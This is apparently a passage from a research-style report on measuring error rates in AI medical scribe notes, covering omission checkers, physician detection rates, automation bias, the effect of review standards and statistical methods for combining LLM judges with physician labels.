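The team also ran the checkers on 261 notes from the commercial scribes in the census. The census reviewers had verified an omission in 87 of these notes and found no error in the other 174.

| Checker | Planted omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged | Real notes with omissions flagged | Real notes with no verified error flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
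| Stepwise version | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single-prompt version | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Every checker flagged a larger share of the real notes than of the planted set, both with and without verified omissions, mainly because real notes leave out more. The stepwise checker marked 2.0 facts as absent per real note, compared with 1.1 in the planted set. Some of the apparent false alarms are therefore probably real omissions that the census missed or excluded as too minor.

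The higher detection rates may also overstate how often the checkers found the omissions. The 87 notes contained 284 verified errors of all kinds, so the ordinary judge or the single-prompt checker may have flagged a note for a different error, such as an invented examination, and been credited with finding the omission. Only the stepwise checker names the missing facts. In 34 of the 45 notes it flagged, an automatic comparison of the wording matched at least one of those facts to the verified omission.

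With a stricter cutoff, the single-prompt checker flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others. It detected only slightly more than the ordinary judge, but with about half the false alarms. The team chose this cutoff using the same notes on which it measured these rates. Under the original rule, false alarm rates ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribe products, so a hospital would have to set its own cutoff using notes from its own scribe.

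### How many errors physicians find

Biro, Handley and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients in a 2025 experiment, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 messages, four of which had faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and the average physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages* reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

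*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the physicians found roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. This suggests that people don't share the language models' particular weakness with omissions. The evidence is weak, because four errors are too few to show that the two types are equally hard to find, and a different choice of omissions could have reversed the result.

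The detection rates also come from conditions unlike those of a sample review. The physicians were answering messages and, by the same account, had no source document to compare with the draft. Auditors who have the transcript and whose only task is to find errors should find more.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, report a figure closer to that situation. Three clinicians read AI-written summaries of visits and hospital stays alongside the source text and highlighted important content that was missing. Working alone, they found 50.4% of the omissions, at 11.4 minutes per review. The omissions had occurred naturally and GPT-5 had labelled them, so some apparent misses may be disagreements about what belongs in a summary. In a separate check, two clinicians agreed with GPT-5's omission labels somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

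In other reviews, software highlighted source sentences that seemed important but missing from the summary. The highlights covered 56.7% of the omissions, and the clinicians found a further 22.3%, for a total of 79.0% in almost exactly the same time. The clinicians therefore found about half of what the software missed, about the same share as when they worked alone. This is weak evidence that highlights don't make readers stop searching, but with three readers and 75 reviews it is far from conclusive.

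The software can be made to catch more, but only by highlighting more text. In larger automated tests, it found about 89% of omissions in both kinds of summary by highlighting 29% of the sentences in visit transcripts and 62% of those in hospital records. A clinician would therefore still have to read most of the hospital record.

Detection rates can be much higher on easier tasks. In a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, also cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, twelve radiologists looked for missing words that could be detected from the text of the report itself. They caught 61.8% on average, and individual rates ranged from 42% to 92%.

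### Trust in the AI and pressure of time

Clinicians can miss errors even when they have reason to look for them. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 experiment in which junior clinicians caught 15.8% of the invented statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, and 13% of participants caught none. The clinicians were no better at finding errors when the stakes for the patient were higher, so a hospital can't assume that its staff will miss only minor errors.

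Training physicians to use AI may not do much to protect them from its errors. Ashoo also describes a randomized trial of physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who received error-prone advice from a language model scored 76% for accuracy, compared with 90% in the control group. Researchers call this tendency to accept a machine's wrong answer automation bias. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect among 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

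Experience partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system, and users of an AI scribe that is usually right have the same reason to trust it.

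Most of these experiments measured whether wrong advice changed a medical decision, which is a different task from comparing a note with its transcript. A reviewer who has the source can settle many questions by checking it, but is probably more tempted to skip the check when the source is long. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, reports that users defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

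The evidence on time pressure is weaker. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research and quality, warns that people rely too heavily on automation, especially when hurried or under a heavy workload, and monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. These findings come from research on automation in general, so the size of the effect on clinicians reviewing AI-written notes is unknown. If the findings apply to these clinicians, planted-error experiments may overestimate how many errors physicians catch at work. Nearly a quarter of the drafts in Biro and colleagues' experiment contained errors, and a clinician who saw one serious error in a hundred notes would have less reason to stay alert.

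### What "every claim checked" leaves out

Even a claim-by-claim audit that makes no errors can pass a dangerous note. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* gives the example of a scribe note that leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If everything in the note were true, a vendor could accurately report that its software had checked every claim and found them all supported, but the next clinician would not know the patient had been given that advice.

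Listing the source's facts first helps, but someone has to decide which ones matter. In the omission benchmark, a physician blindly regraded ten facts that the stepwise checker had treated as critical and agreed on only one. After seeing more context, the physician agreed on six. All ten were clinically relevant, but a stricter definition of "critical" would have produced fewer flags and different detection rates.

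A reader with the transcript can notice a missing fact without a list, but will often miss it. If 1,500 of a clinic's 10,000 monthly notes each lacked one important fact, a random sample of 200 would include about 30 of those notes. If the physicians found half of the omissions, as the clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study did, they would report an omission rate of 7.5% when the true rate is 15%.

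The single-prompt checker could be run on all 10,000 notes. At the rates measured on real notes with the stricter cutoff, it would flag 483 of the 1,500 notes with omissions and 442 of the 8,500 without. The other 1,017 notes with omissions would pass. A note that passed would still have an 11% chance of lacking an important fact, compared with 15% for an unchecked note.

The clinic could measure its own physicians' detection rate by planting omissions in some of the notes they review. If they found 25 of 50 planted omissions, the confidence interval would run from 36% to 64%. That would be imprecise, but enough to show that the reported 7.5% was far too low.

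## The same notes counted under different standards

When researchers plant an error in a note, they already know it counts as one. In an ordinary note, someone has to decide whether a discrepancy is serious enough to count, and careful reviewers set different standards. The scribe census by Fox and colleagues measured how much the choice of standard matters by counting errors in the same notes under several of them.

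### From 13,678 candidates to 618 findings

Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which also produced the omission benchmark. Their 142 consultations yielded 565 notes from three scribes, because one scribe wrote up each consultation with two templates. Language models then counted the errors in three stages:

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times. Eleven of the searches each looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or an invented examination, and the last looked for anything else. Together they proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
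2. The same model rated the importance of each candidate. The researchers dropped those with low ratings, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each compared every remaining candidate with the full note and transcript, under instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so. Both rejected 4,663 candidates and both kept 423. A third model, GPT-5.4, settled the other 812 and kept 195 of them.

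That left 618 verified findings, the basis for the headline rate of 31.3% of notes. The searches and reviews cost about $530 in model fees, or 94 cents a note. At the 23 minutes per note assumed earlier, one physician would have needed about 217 hours to check the same notes.

The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medication (111), followed by invented names and sexes (93). One note called a patient Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy drug, when the patient's name was inaudible. The models also graded 617 findings against a written rubric and rated 476 of them critical, meaning the error could plausibly change the patient's care or safety.

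Real errors could be missed at every stage. Nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that the importance filter removed, and the panel never saw errors that all 12 searches missed. Fox and colleagues therefore treat 31.3% as a minimum under their own standard, setting aside any findings the panel wrongly kept.

### One changed instruction

To measure the effect of the panel's standard, the researchers drew a sample of 115 notes, about a fifth of the total, and had Claude Opus 5 review their 1,295 candidate errors again. The notes, transcripts and settings were the same, and only the review instruction and its closing question changed.

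Under the original, strict instruction, the model had to reject a candidate error if it was a paraphrase, a normal documentation convention, a justified clinical inference or clinically immaterial, or if there was doubt. Under the lenient instruction, it had to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice". The strict instruction gives the lower error rate because "strict" here means requiring more before counting something as an error.

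| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates kept | Share kept | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 121 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 230 | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Strict | 134 | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 1,023 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction multiplied the number of errors counted by eight and a half. Of the 1,295 candidates, 902 went from rejected to kept, and none went from kept to rejected. The lenient review also kept all 134 candidates that the full panel had kept, so the two standards have different thresholds but don't contradict each other about which errors are worst.

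With the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 did. Using two models and a tiebreaker kept only one percentage point more of the candidates than using Claude Opus 5 alone. A hospital that adds a second model to make its audit more rigorous may therefore see little change in its measured error rate, although changing a few sentences in the prompt could change it a lot.

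The experiment doesn't show which part of the instruction matters most, because the two versions differ in the burden of proof, whether minor errors count, and whether a documentation convention can excuse an error. The ratio also depends on the low starting point. From a base of 9.3%, keeping every candidate would have raised the count only about elevenfold.

Changing the reviewers' instructions also changes which errors look common. The strict panel kept 4.3% of the candidate errors involving text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer kept 88.5%. A reviewer told to look for an excuse can easily find one for a misplaced sentence, but most reviewers would want it moved.

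In the full census, the panel kept 32.2% of candidates about wrong doses or measured values, 24.6% of those about invented content and only 6.1% of those about omissions. A model can check a dose against the transcript, but to confirm an omission it has to judge what the note should have contained. This helps explain why omissions made up 23% of the census findings, compared with between 54% and 86% of the errors in earlier audits by human reviewers. If the panel had kept omissions at the same rate as inventions, omissions would have been the largest class. In the census, 15.4% of notes had at least one omission, close to the 18% in Taylor and colleagues' pilot, but the methods differed so much that the match could be a coincidence.

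Even comparisons between products depended on the standard. The strict panel kept a share of candidates 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, the ratio was 1.2 and the two worse scribes changed places, so a hospital choosing between those two would have reached opposite conclusions under the two standards.

### What full coverage adds

If a hospital's software checks all 10,000 notes in a month, its count has no sampling error. For the 115 notes in the experiment, the strict panel's rate was 27.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 20.5% to 36.6%, or roughly 8 points either way. Changing the instruction moved the rate by 69 points, and checking more notes would not reduce that difference.

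Two hospitals could therefore use the same scribe and audit every note, yet one could report an error rate of 28% and the other 97%. Both counts could be complete and follow each hospital's stated rules.

A standard can change without anyone deciding to change it. If a vendor switched judge models but kept the same prompt, the share of notes counted as faulty could double from one month to the next, even though the scribe hadn't changed. The share differed twofold between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier version of the census panel kept 37.3% of its candidates in a pilot, compared with 10.5% in the final study, but the notes, models and search methods had changed too. Fox and colleagues ran the final panel only once, at a setting that makes a model's answers vary, so they can't say how much a repeat of the audit would differ.

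Physicians who review a sample also apply a standard, part of which is usually unwritten. Software has the advantage that its instruction is text anyone can read and replace. A hospital could rerun the software's review stage under a second instruction and publish both rates. Repeating the physicians' review under a second standard would take as many hours as the original, and the physicians might remember their earlier verdicts.

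### Clinicians who upheld nearly everything

Clinical judgement is one possible way to choose between the standards. In the blinded check described earlier, Fox and colleagues' two clinicians each judged a separate random selection of candidates. They saw each candidate with its supporting quotations, the full note and the full transcript.

| | Findings the panel kept | Candidates the panel rejected |
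|---|---|---|
| Physician author | 20 of 21 judged genuine | 9 of 9 judged genuine |
| Independent clinician | 12 of 12 judged genuine | 4 of 4 judged genuine |

On its own, the middle column suggests that nearly all the published findings are real. The physician author rejected only one, about why a patient had stopped taking a medicine, because the transcript marked that part of the recording as uncertain.

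The last column is harder to reconcile with an accurate panel. All 13 rejected candidates came from a group of 1,697 that the panel had rated highly important but rejected. In one, the scribe had recorded a general teaching point about meningitis as though the clinician had seen the rash it described. In another, a scribe had turned a patient's ambiguous "yes" into a confirmed list of current medicines. If the physician author was right about all nine, the exact 95% interval for the share of genuine errors in this group starts at 66%. At that lower bound, the group would contain more than 1,100 genuine errors, nearly twice the 618 reported in the census, and the panel would have kept fewer than a quarter of the important errors it reviewed.

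The alternative is that clinicians tend to agree with a specific, well-presented accusation. Let π be the share of the panel's findings that are real, a the share of real errors that clinicians accept, and b the share of false alarms that they accept. They will then uphold, on average,

πa + (1 − π)b

If clinicians accept every real error and only 10% of false alarms, they will uphold 95% of the panel's findings only if about 94% are real. But if they instead accept 95% of false alarms, they will uphold at least 95% of findings however accurate the panel is. For example, they would uphold 97.5% if half the findings were wrong.

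The study can't distinguish these cases because it didn't measure b. Every item was a discrepancy that a model had proposed, and none was known to be false. To measure b, the researchers could add decoys, such as a claim that a note omits an allergy it clearly records. If the clinicians rejected 18 of 20 decoys, their approval of the panel's findings would be meaningful evidence that those findings were correct.

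There is some evidence that the physician author was willing to reject candidate omissions. In another session, the same physician reviewed ten omissions the panel had rejected, declined to judge two, and found that none of the other eight was a real omission the study should have counted. But the question was worded differently, most items showed only part of the note, and the selection included candidates of little importance. Any of these differences could explain why the physician rejected all eight in that session but accepted all nine panel-rejected candidates in the main check.

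### Two error rates for the same notes

Clinicians who are given a list of suspected errors may simply agree with it, which can't happen when they look for errors unaided. Fox and colleagues cite an August 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues, all affiliated with the vendor whose scribe they were testing. They compared AI notes with clinicians' notes for 385 consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians who read the same notes unaided found errors in 6.2%. Bergman and colleagues present the two figures as a range and do not choose between them.

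The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the software may have flagged many correct notes. The table shows three possibilities that fit both figures, assuming the clinicians raised no false alarms and the software caught every faulty note.

| True share of faulty notes | Faulty notes the clinicians caught | Software flags that were real | Sound notes the software wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
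| 24.4% | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| 12.4% | 50% | 51% | 14% |
| 6.2% | 100% | 25% | 19% |

The planted-error experiments support the first two rows. In those experiments, physicians found between about a quarter and a half of the errors in AI-written messages and summaries. Unaided reviewers of scribe notes are therefore unlikely to have found every error, and on that evidence alone, 6.2% is probably too low.

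Other evidence points to over-flagging, or at least to a standard that many clinicians don't share. In a separate vendor comparison that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers recorded hallucinations in 31% of AI notes but also in 20% of the notes physicians had written for the same visits. Physicians do make mistakes, but some of what reviewers flagged in their notes may be ordinary documentation habits.

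In another 2026 study, Bergman and colleagues also asked ten clinicians whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement (AC1) was only 0.24, which means that two of them gave the same verdict on at most 62% of the flags on average. They can't all have accepted every flag, so the near-unanimous approval in the census may not be typical. Their disagreement also means that clinicians' judgement would not have supplied a single correct rate.

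### Inference or invention

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) shows one source of over-flagging more clearly. The researchers, who work at Augnito, a seller of clinical documentation software, used a language model to write SOAP notes from 100 anonymized transcripts and had LLM judges look for hallucinations. SOAP notes divide a visit into the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan.

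A literal judge that marked any information nobody had directly stated found a mean hallucination rate of 35.2%. The revised judge, which also accepted paraphrases and any reasonable inference a trained clinician would draw, found a rate of 9.1%. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

Suppose a patient describes burning pain after meals and six months of daily ibuprofen, and the note lists peptic ulcer disease as a working diagnosis, though the clinician never mentioned it. The literal judge would mark the diagnosis as a hallucination, while the revised judge would mark it as supported. Vachhani and colleagues argue that the revised judge is right because writing a clinical note involves interpretation. They also warn that training a scribe against a literal judge could suppress useful clinical reasoning.

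There is also a good argument for the literal rule. A plausible diagnosis can still be one the clinician didn't make, and the next reader of the record will assume the clinician did. The revised rule leaves room for dispute because it accepts inferences from what the patient reports but rejects procedures that nobody mentioned. In the sore-throat note, one judge could accept the redness as a fair inference from the patient's description, while another could reject the examination as an invention.

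The fall from 35.2% to 9.1% came partly from the change of standard and partly from correcting plain mistakes. The revised judge could also consult databases of medical terms and drug names, and it checked for support in the facts from every section of the note. The literal judge lacked that cross-check, so it could flag a reference to a penicillin allergy in the plan even when the allergy appeared among the facts about the patient's history. The near match with the human rate doesn't by itself show agreement on which claims to flag, since two reviewers can each flag about a tenth of the claims and choose mostly different ones.

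Fox and colleagues' strict instruction excused justified inferences, yet their panel still found errors in almost a third of the notes, so over-literal reading can't account for every high rate. Missed errors and over-flagging probably both contribute, on different kinds of item. If a note halves a dose that the doctor stated clearly and the reviewing clinician doesn't report it, the clinician has almost certainly missed the error. If the dispute is about an unspoken diagnosis or a sentence under the wrong heading, the clinician may have read the passage and found it acceptable.

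Researchers could return to the notes that only the software had flagged, show clinicians each disputed passage mixed with decoys, and ask whether they had overlooked it or had seen it and let it stand. Without that step, readers can infer little from the ratio of 24.4% to 6.2% about how good the clinicians or the software are.

### An audit of 1,047 benchmark answers

MedCalc-Bench is a widely used test of whether language models can calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of stroke, from a written case. Its creators used GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts from each case and scripts to calculate the reference answers, or labels. They also reviewed the test questions by hand. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked the accuracy of the labels in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*.

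Their software checked all 1,047 labels in the test set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated each answer five times from the case and question alone, using web search for the scoring rules and a tool for the arithmetic. When at least four answers agreed, or three agreed and another was very close, the software recorded a new label. It did so for 887 questions. In 220 of them, the new label differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 the software flagged the case as lacking information the question needed. That made 286 suspect labels, or 27.3% of the test set.

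The mistakes were often basic. GPT-4 appears to have confused haemoglobin with albumin in one case, which gave a physiologically impossible value. A script counted one part of a coma score twice. Another question asked for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

Three physicians then recalculated 50 of the 286 suspect answers without seeing the original label or the software's replacement. One of the researchers had chosen the 50 from a list ranked by how far the two labels disagreed. The original label matched the physician's answer in 10 cases, and the replacement matched in 37.

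Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27.3% of the labels are probably wrong, a stronger claim than the physician check supports. If the 50 cases the physicians checked were typical of the suspect labels, about 229 of the 286 would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. The true number among the 286 could be lower, because those cases came from a list that put the largest disagreements first. Errors among the 761 labels that the software didn't flag would raise the total, and for 160 of those labels, the software's five answers never agreed sufficiently.

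Even here, the count depended partly on the standard. The software flagged any numerical difference above 5%, so a score of 3 instead of 4 made a label suspect. In the comparison with physicians, a whole-number score below 20 counted as correct if it was within one point. Some questions also had several defensible answers. A case might cover weeks of illness with no indication of which day to score, and guidelines for converting methadone to an equivalent dose of morphine have changed. An older US rule multiplied higher doses by 12, while the current one uses 4.7.

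Ye and colleagues graded four leading models against both the benchmark's original labels and the corrected ones. Accuracy was 16 to 23 percentage points lower against the original labels, so much of the models' apparent error came from mistakes in those labels.

If the physicians had instead recalculated a random 50 of the 1,047 answers, they would probably have found between 11 and 14 wrong labels, based on error rates of 22% and 27.3%. Eleven would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 36%, and 14 would give about 16% to 42%. Either result would have shown with a small fraction of the effort that the benchmark had a serious problem, but it would not have shown whether an eighth or a third of the labels were wrong.

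The random review would also have corrected far fewer labels. To find 40 wrong ones, the physicians would have had to recalculate about 150 to 180 answers. But the 80% error rate they found among the disputed labels can't be used to estimate the rate for the whole benchmark or for the labels the software passed. About 36 of a random 50 would have come from the 761 unflagged labels, where the physicians could have found mistakes that Gemini and GPT-4 had both made.

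## Correcting and combining the two protocols

The physicians in Ye and colleagues' study checked only labels that the software disputed, so their verdicts couldn't give an error rate for the whole benchmark. A hospital can avoid this problem by choosing in advance which claims its physicians will judge and then combining their verdicts with the checker's. Statisticians have several methods for this, and some yield far more information than others from the same physician hours.

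They all use the same invented example. A clinic's scribe writes 10,000 notes in a month with 30 claims each, and 2% of the 300,000 claims are wrong. The clinic's checker has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,800 | 14,700 | 19,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,200 | 279,300 | 280,500 |
| Total | 6,000 | 294,000 | 300,000 |

The checker flags 6.5% of claims, more than three times the true error rate, and only 24.6% of the flagged claims are wrong. The clinic knows that 19,500 claims are flagged and 280,500 are not, but it doesn't know how many in each group are wrong. Unless noted otherwise, the calculations below assume that physicians' verdicts are always right and that claims are independent.

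### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The earlier formula for the error rate that imperfect physicians report also works for the checker. With p as the true share of wrong claims, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, its flag rate f is

f = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.015 / 0.75, which recovers the true 2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapted it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

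To use the formula, the clinic has to measure the checker's sensitivity and specificity on claims that physicians have labelled. Suppose this validation set contains 200 correct claims and the checker flagged ten of them. The estimated false-alarm rate is 5%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4% to 9.0%. The corrected error rate is 5.3% if the false-alarm rate is 2.4%, but at 9.0% the formula gives a negative number, which the clinic would have to report as zero.

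The corrected rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to about 5%, even if the sensitivity is exactly 80%. The checker has already examined every claim, so the 6.5% flag rate has no sampling error. Running it on more claims would not narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from the 200 claims that physicians labelled.

Uncertainty about sensitivity matters much less here than uncertainty about how often the checker flags correct claims. If the checker caught 40 of 50 wrong claims, the interval for its sensitivity would run from 66% to 90%, and across that interval the corrected rate would fall only from 2.4% to 1.8%. Correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to one, so a small error in the estimated rate of false flags has a large effect.

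Applying the formula can be a poor use of physicians' time. To get a margin of error of 1 percentage point, the clinic would need a validation set with about 3,100 correct claims. Physicians could get the same margin by judging about 750 random claims and ignoring the checker. Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting a judge's verdicts is more precise than using the same number of labels for a direct estimate. For the clinic, the correction would be more precise only if the checker's specificity were above about 99.1%. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a public collection of votes on chatbot answers, was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

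### The correction on clinical answers

*Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) applied the correction to clinical text. GPT-4o judged answers to 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries. Three medical students also judged 100 answers, and their majority verdict was the reference standard. GPT-4o accepted 83 of the 87 answers that the students considered correct and 2 of the 13 that they considered wrong.

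The correction lowered some models' scores and raised others'. BioMistral, a small medical model, fell from 53.8% correct to 48.1%, while Qwen3 rose from 92.4% to 96.3%. The raw score is too high when most answers are wrong, because the judge's mistaken acceptances then outnumber its mistaken rejections, and too low when nearly all answers are right, because the reverse is true. With GPT-4o's measured error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when about 77% of answers are correct, and DeepSeek's score stayed at 76.9%.

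Liao and colleagues call the corrected results more reliable, but the key error rate was estimated from only 13 wrong answers. The exact confidence interval for two out of 13 runs from 1.9% to 45%. Over that range, BioMistral's corrected accuracy would fall from about 55% to 17%. The published figure of 48.1% plus or minus 5.0 appears to reflect only the variation between parts of the test set.

The reference standard was also weak, since the three students had a kappa of only 0.287 before the majority vote. The paper says the 100 answers match GPT-4o's overall split of 63% accepted and 37% rejected, but its table shows GPT-4o accepting 85 of them.

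The formula can fail badly, as work outside medicine shows. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a case where three of the four corrected rates fell below zero when specificity was measured on three labels. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of LLM judges, 30 of 35 corrected accuracies were above 100%. For 28 of them, the whole confidence interval was above 100%, so the likely cause was a poor fit between the formula and the data, not just sampling noise.

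Even a well-designed validation set can give an impossible result. With 200 correct claims, the clinic has a 13% chance of measuring a false-alarm rate above 6.5%, which makes its corrected error rate negative. Setting the estimate to zero doesn't remove the uncertainty, so the clinic still needs to report the upper limit.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a practical way to calculate an interval. The researchers applied the correction to a classifier that compared comments on 82 scientific papers. They resampled whole papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values of sensitivity and specificity from the range consistent with their validation set. A hospital could resample notes instead of papers in the same way.

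### Checker errors that do not average out

The clinic's checker wrongly flags 14,700 claims and misses only 1,200, so its raw count is too high every month. Its mistakes would cancel out over many claims if they were random and equally common in both directions, but they are mostly false flags. The correction removes this bias only if the checker makes mistakes at the same rates on the clinic's notes as it did on the validation set.

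Suppose the vendor updates the scribe, and the new version paraphrases more freely. The error rate stays at 2%, but the checker now wrongly flags 6% of correct claims instead of 5%. The flag rate rises to 7.5%, and a clinic that still uses the old specificity will calculate an error rate of 3.3%. It would wrongly conclude that the update had made the scribe much worse, and checking more notes would only make it more confident.

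*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this problem by comparing two language models that had answered the same exam questions. On biology questions, measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for the other gave a confident but wrong result, in which the better model appeared worse. The formula's denominator is Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Any mismatch in the error rates is divided by J, so a weak judge magnifies it. For one of the judges in the biology test, J was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's.

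Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the models can't share a validation set. If it includes zero, sharing may still be wrong, because a small validation set could have missed a real difference. Liao and colleagues took this risk by using error rates from 100 labelled BioMistral answers to correct the scores of four other models as well.

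### Prediction-powered inference

A Rogan-Gladen correction uses physicians' labels only to estimate the checker's error rates. If the physicians label a random sample, their labels also provide a direct estimate of how many claims are wrong, which the correction does not use. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does use it. *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference*, a tutorial with examples from medicine, environmental science and social science, presents the method as a way to use cheap predictions when the real measurement is too expensive to make on everyone.

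Physicians score a claim 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is correct, and the checker scores it 1 if flagged and 0 if not. The estimate is the checker's average score over all claims, plus the average difference between the two scores (physician minus checker) in the random sample. In the example, the checker's average over all claims is 6.5%. In a typical random sample, physicians find 2% of claims wrong and the checker flags 6.5%, a difference of −4.5 points. Adding this difference to the checker's average over all claims gives an estimate of 2%.

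Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this estimate is unbiased and give its exact variance. When the checker has run on far more claims than the n that physicians labelled, the variance is close to

[p(1 − Se) + (1 − p)(1 − Sp) − (f − p)²] / n

For the clinic, this variance is (0.004 + 0.049 − 0.002) / n, or 0.0510 / n. The variance using the physicians' labels alone is p(1 − p) / n, or 0.0196 / n. Adding the checker makes the estimate 2.6 times as variable.

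A sample of 300 claims contains about six wrong claims, but the physician and the checker disagree on about 16, nearly all of them false alarms. The number of disagreements varies more from sample to sample than the number of wrong claims, so a method that depends on the disagreements is less precise.

A tuned version avoids the problem by giving the checker less weight:

estimate = physicians' rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate overall − flag rate in the sample)

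Setting λ to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 leaves out the checker. The best value here is the difference between the error rates of flagged and unflagged claims, 24.6% minus 0.4%, or about 0.24. If 8% of the sampled claims were flagged instead of 6.5%, the sample would probably contain too many errors, and the tuned estimate would be 0.36 points lower than the physicians' rate.

With this weight, the variance falls to 0.0160 / n, 18% below that of physicians' labels alone. Chen and colleagues also show that, in large samples, no method can achieve a lower variance when physicians label claims chosen without regard to the flags. An alternative is to estimate the error rate, sensitivity and specificity together by maximum likelihood, which gives the same 18% reduction under Chen and colleagues' formula. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a version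 that also limits how inaccurate the judge can be.

Lee and colleagues showed in simulations that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if errors are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the claims the clinic wants to measure. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't have this weakness. Suppose physicians label claims in June, when 2% are wrong, and the error rate doubles to 4% in July while the checker's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The July flag rate is 8%. The Rogan-Gladen formula correctly gives 4%, but prediction-powered inference with June's labels gives 3.5% in its plain version and 2.4% in its tuned version. A clinic that uses prediction-powered inference therefore needs new labels from each month it reports on.

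### Dividing the physicians' labels by flag

To do better than 18%, the clinic has to choose which claims physicians label. Most of its uncertainty about individual claims is in the small flagged group, where one claim in four is wrong. A simple random sample of 300 would include only about 20 flagged claims.

Instead, the clinic can draw separate random samples from the flagged and unflagged claims. It then weights each sample's error rate by that group's share of all claims:

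estimate = 0.065 × (share wrong among flagged) + 0.935 × (share wrong among unflagged)

This estimate remains unbiased however the clinic divides the labels between the two groups, provided each group gets some. The best division, called Neyman allocation, gives each group labels in proportion to its share of all claims multiplied by the standard deviation of its verdicts. For verdicts of right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(r(1 − r)), where r is the group's error rate.

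| | Share of claims | Error rate | Standard deviation | Share × standard deviation | Labels out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.065 | 24.6% | 0.431 | 0.0280 | 94 |
| Not flagged | 0.935 | 0.43% | 0.065 | 0.0610 | 206 |

The variance of the estimate is the square of the sum of the two products, divided by the number of labels, or 0.0890² / 300. This is about 60% lower than with a simple random sample, which would need about 740 labels to reach the same variance.

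| How the clinic uses 300 physician labels | Variance compared with physicians' labels alone | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction, random sample | 4.5 times | 3.4 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 2.6 times | 2.6 points |
| Physicians' labels alone, random sample | 1 | 1.6 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.82 times | 1.4 points |
| Samples in proportion to group size (about 20 flagged, 280 unflagged) | 0.82 times | 1.4 points |
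| Best division (94 flagged, 206 unflagged) | 0.40 times | 1.0 point |

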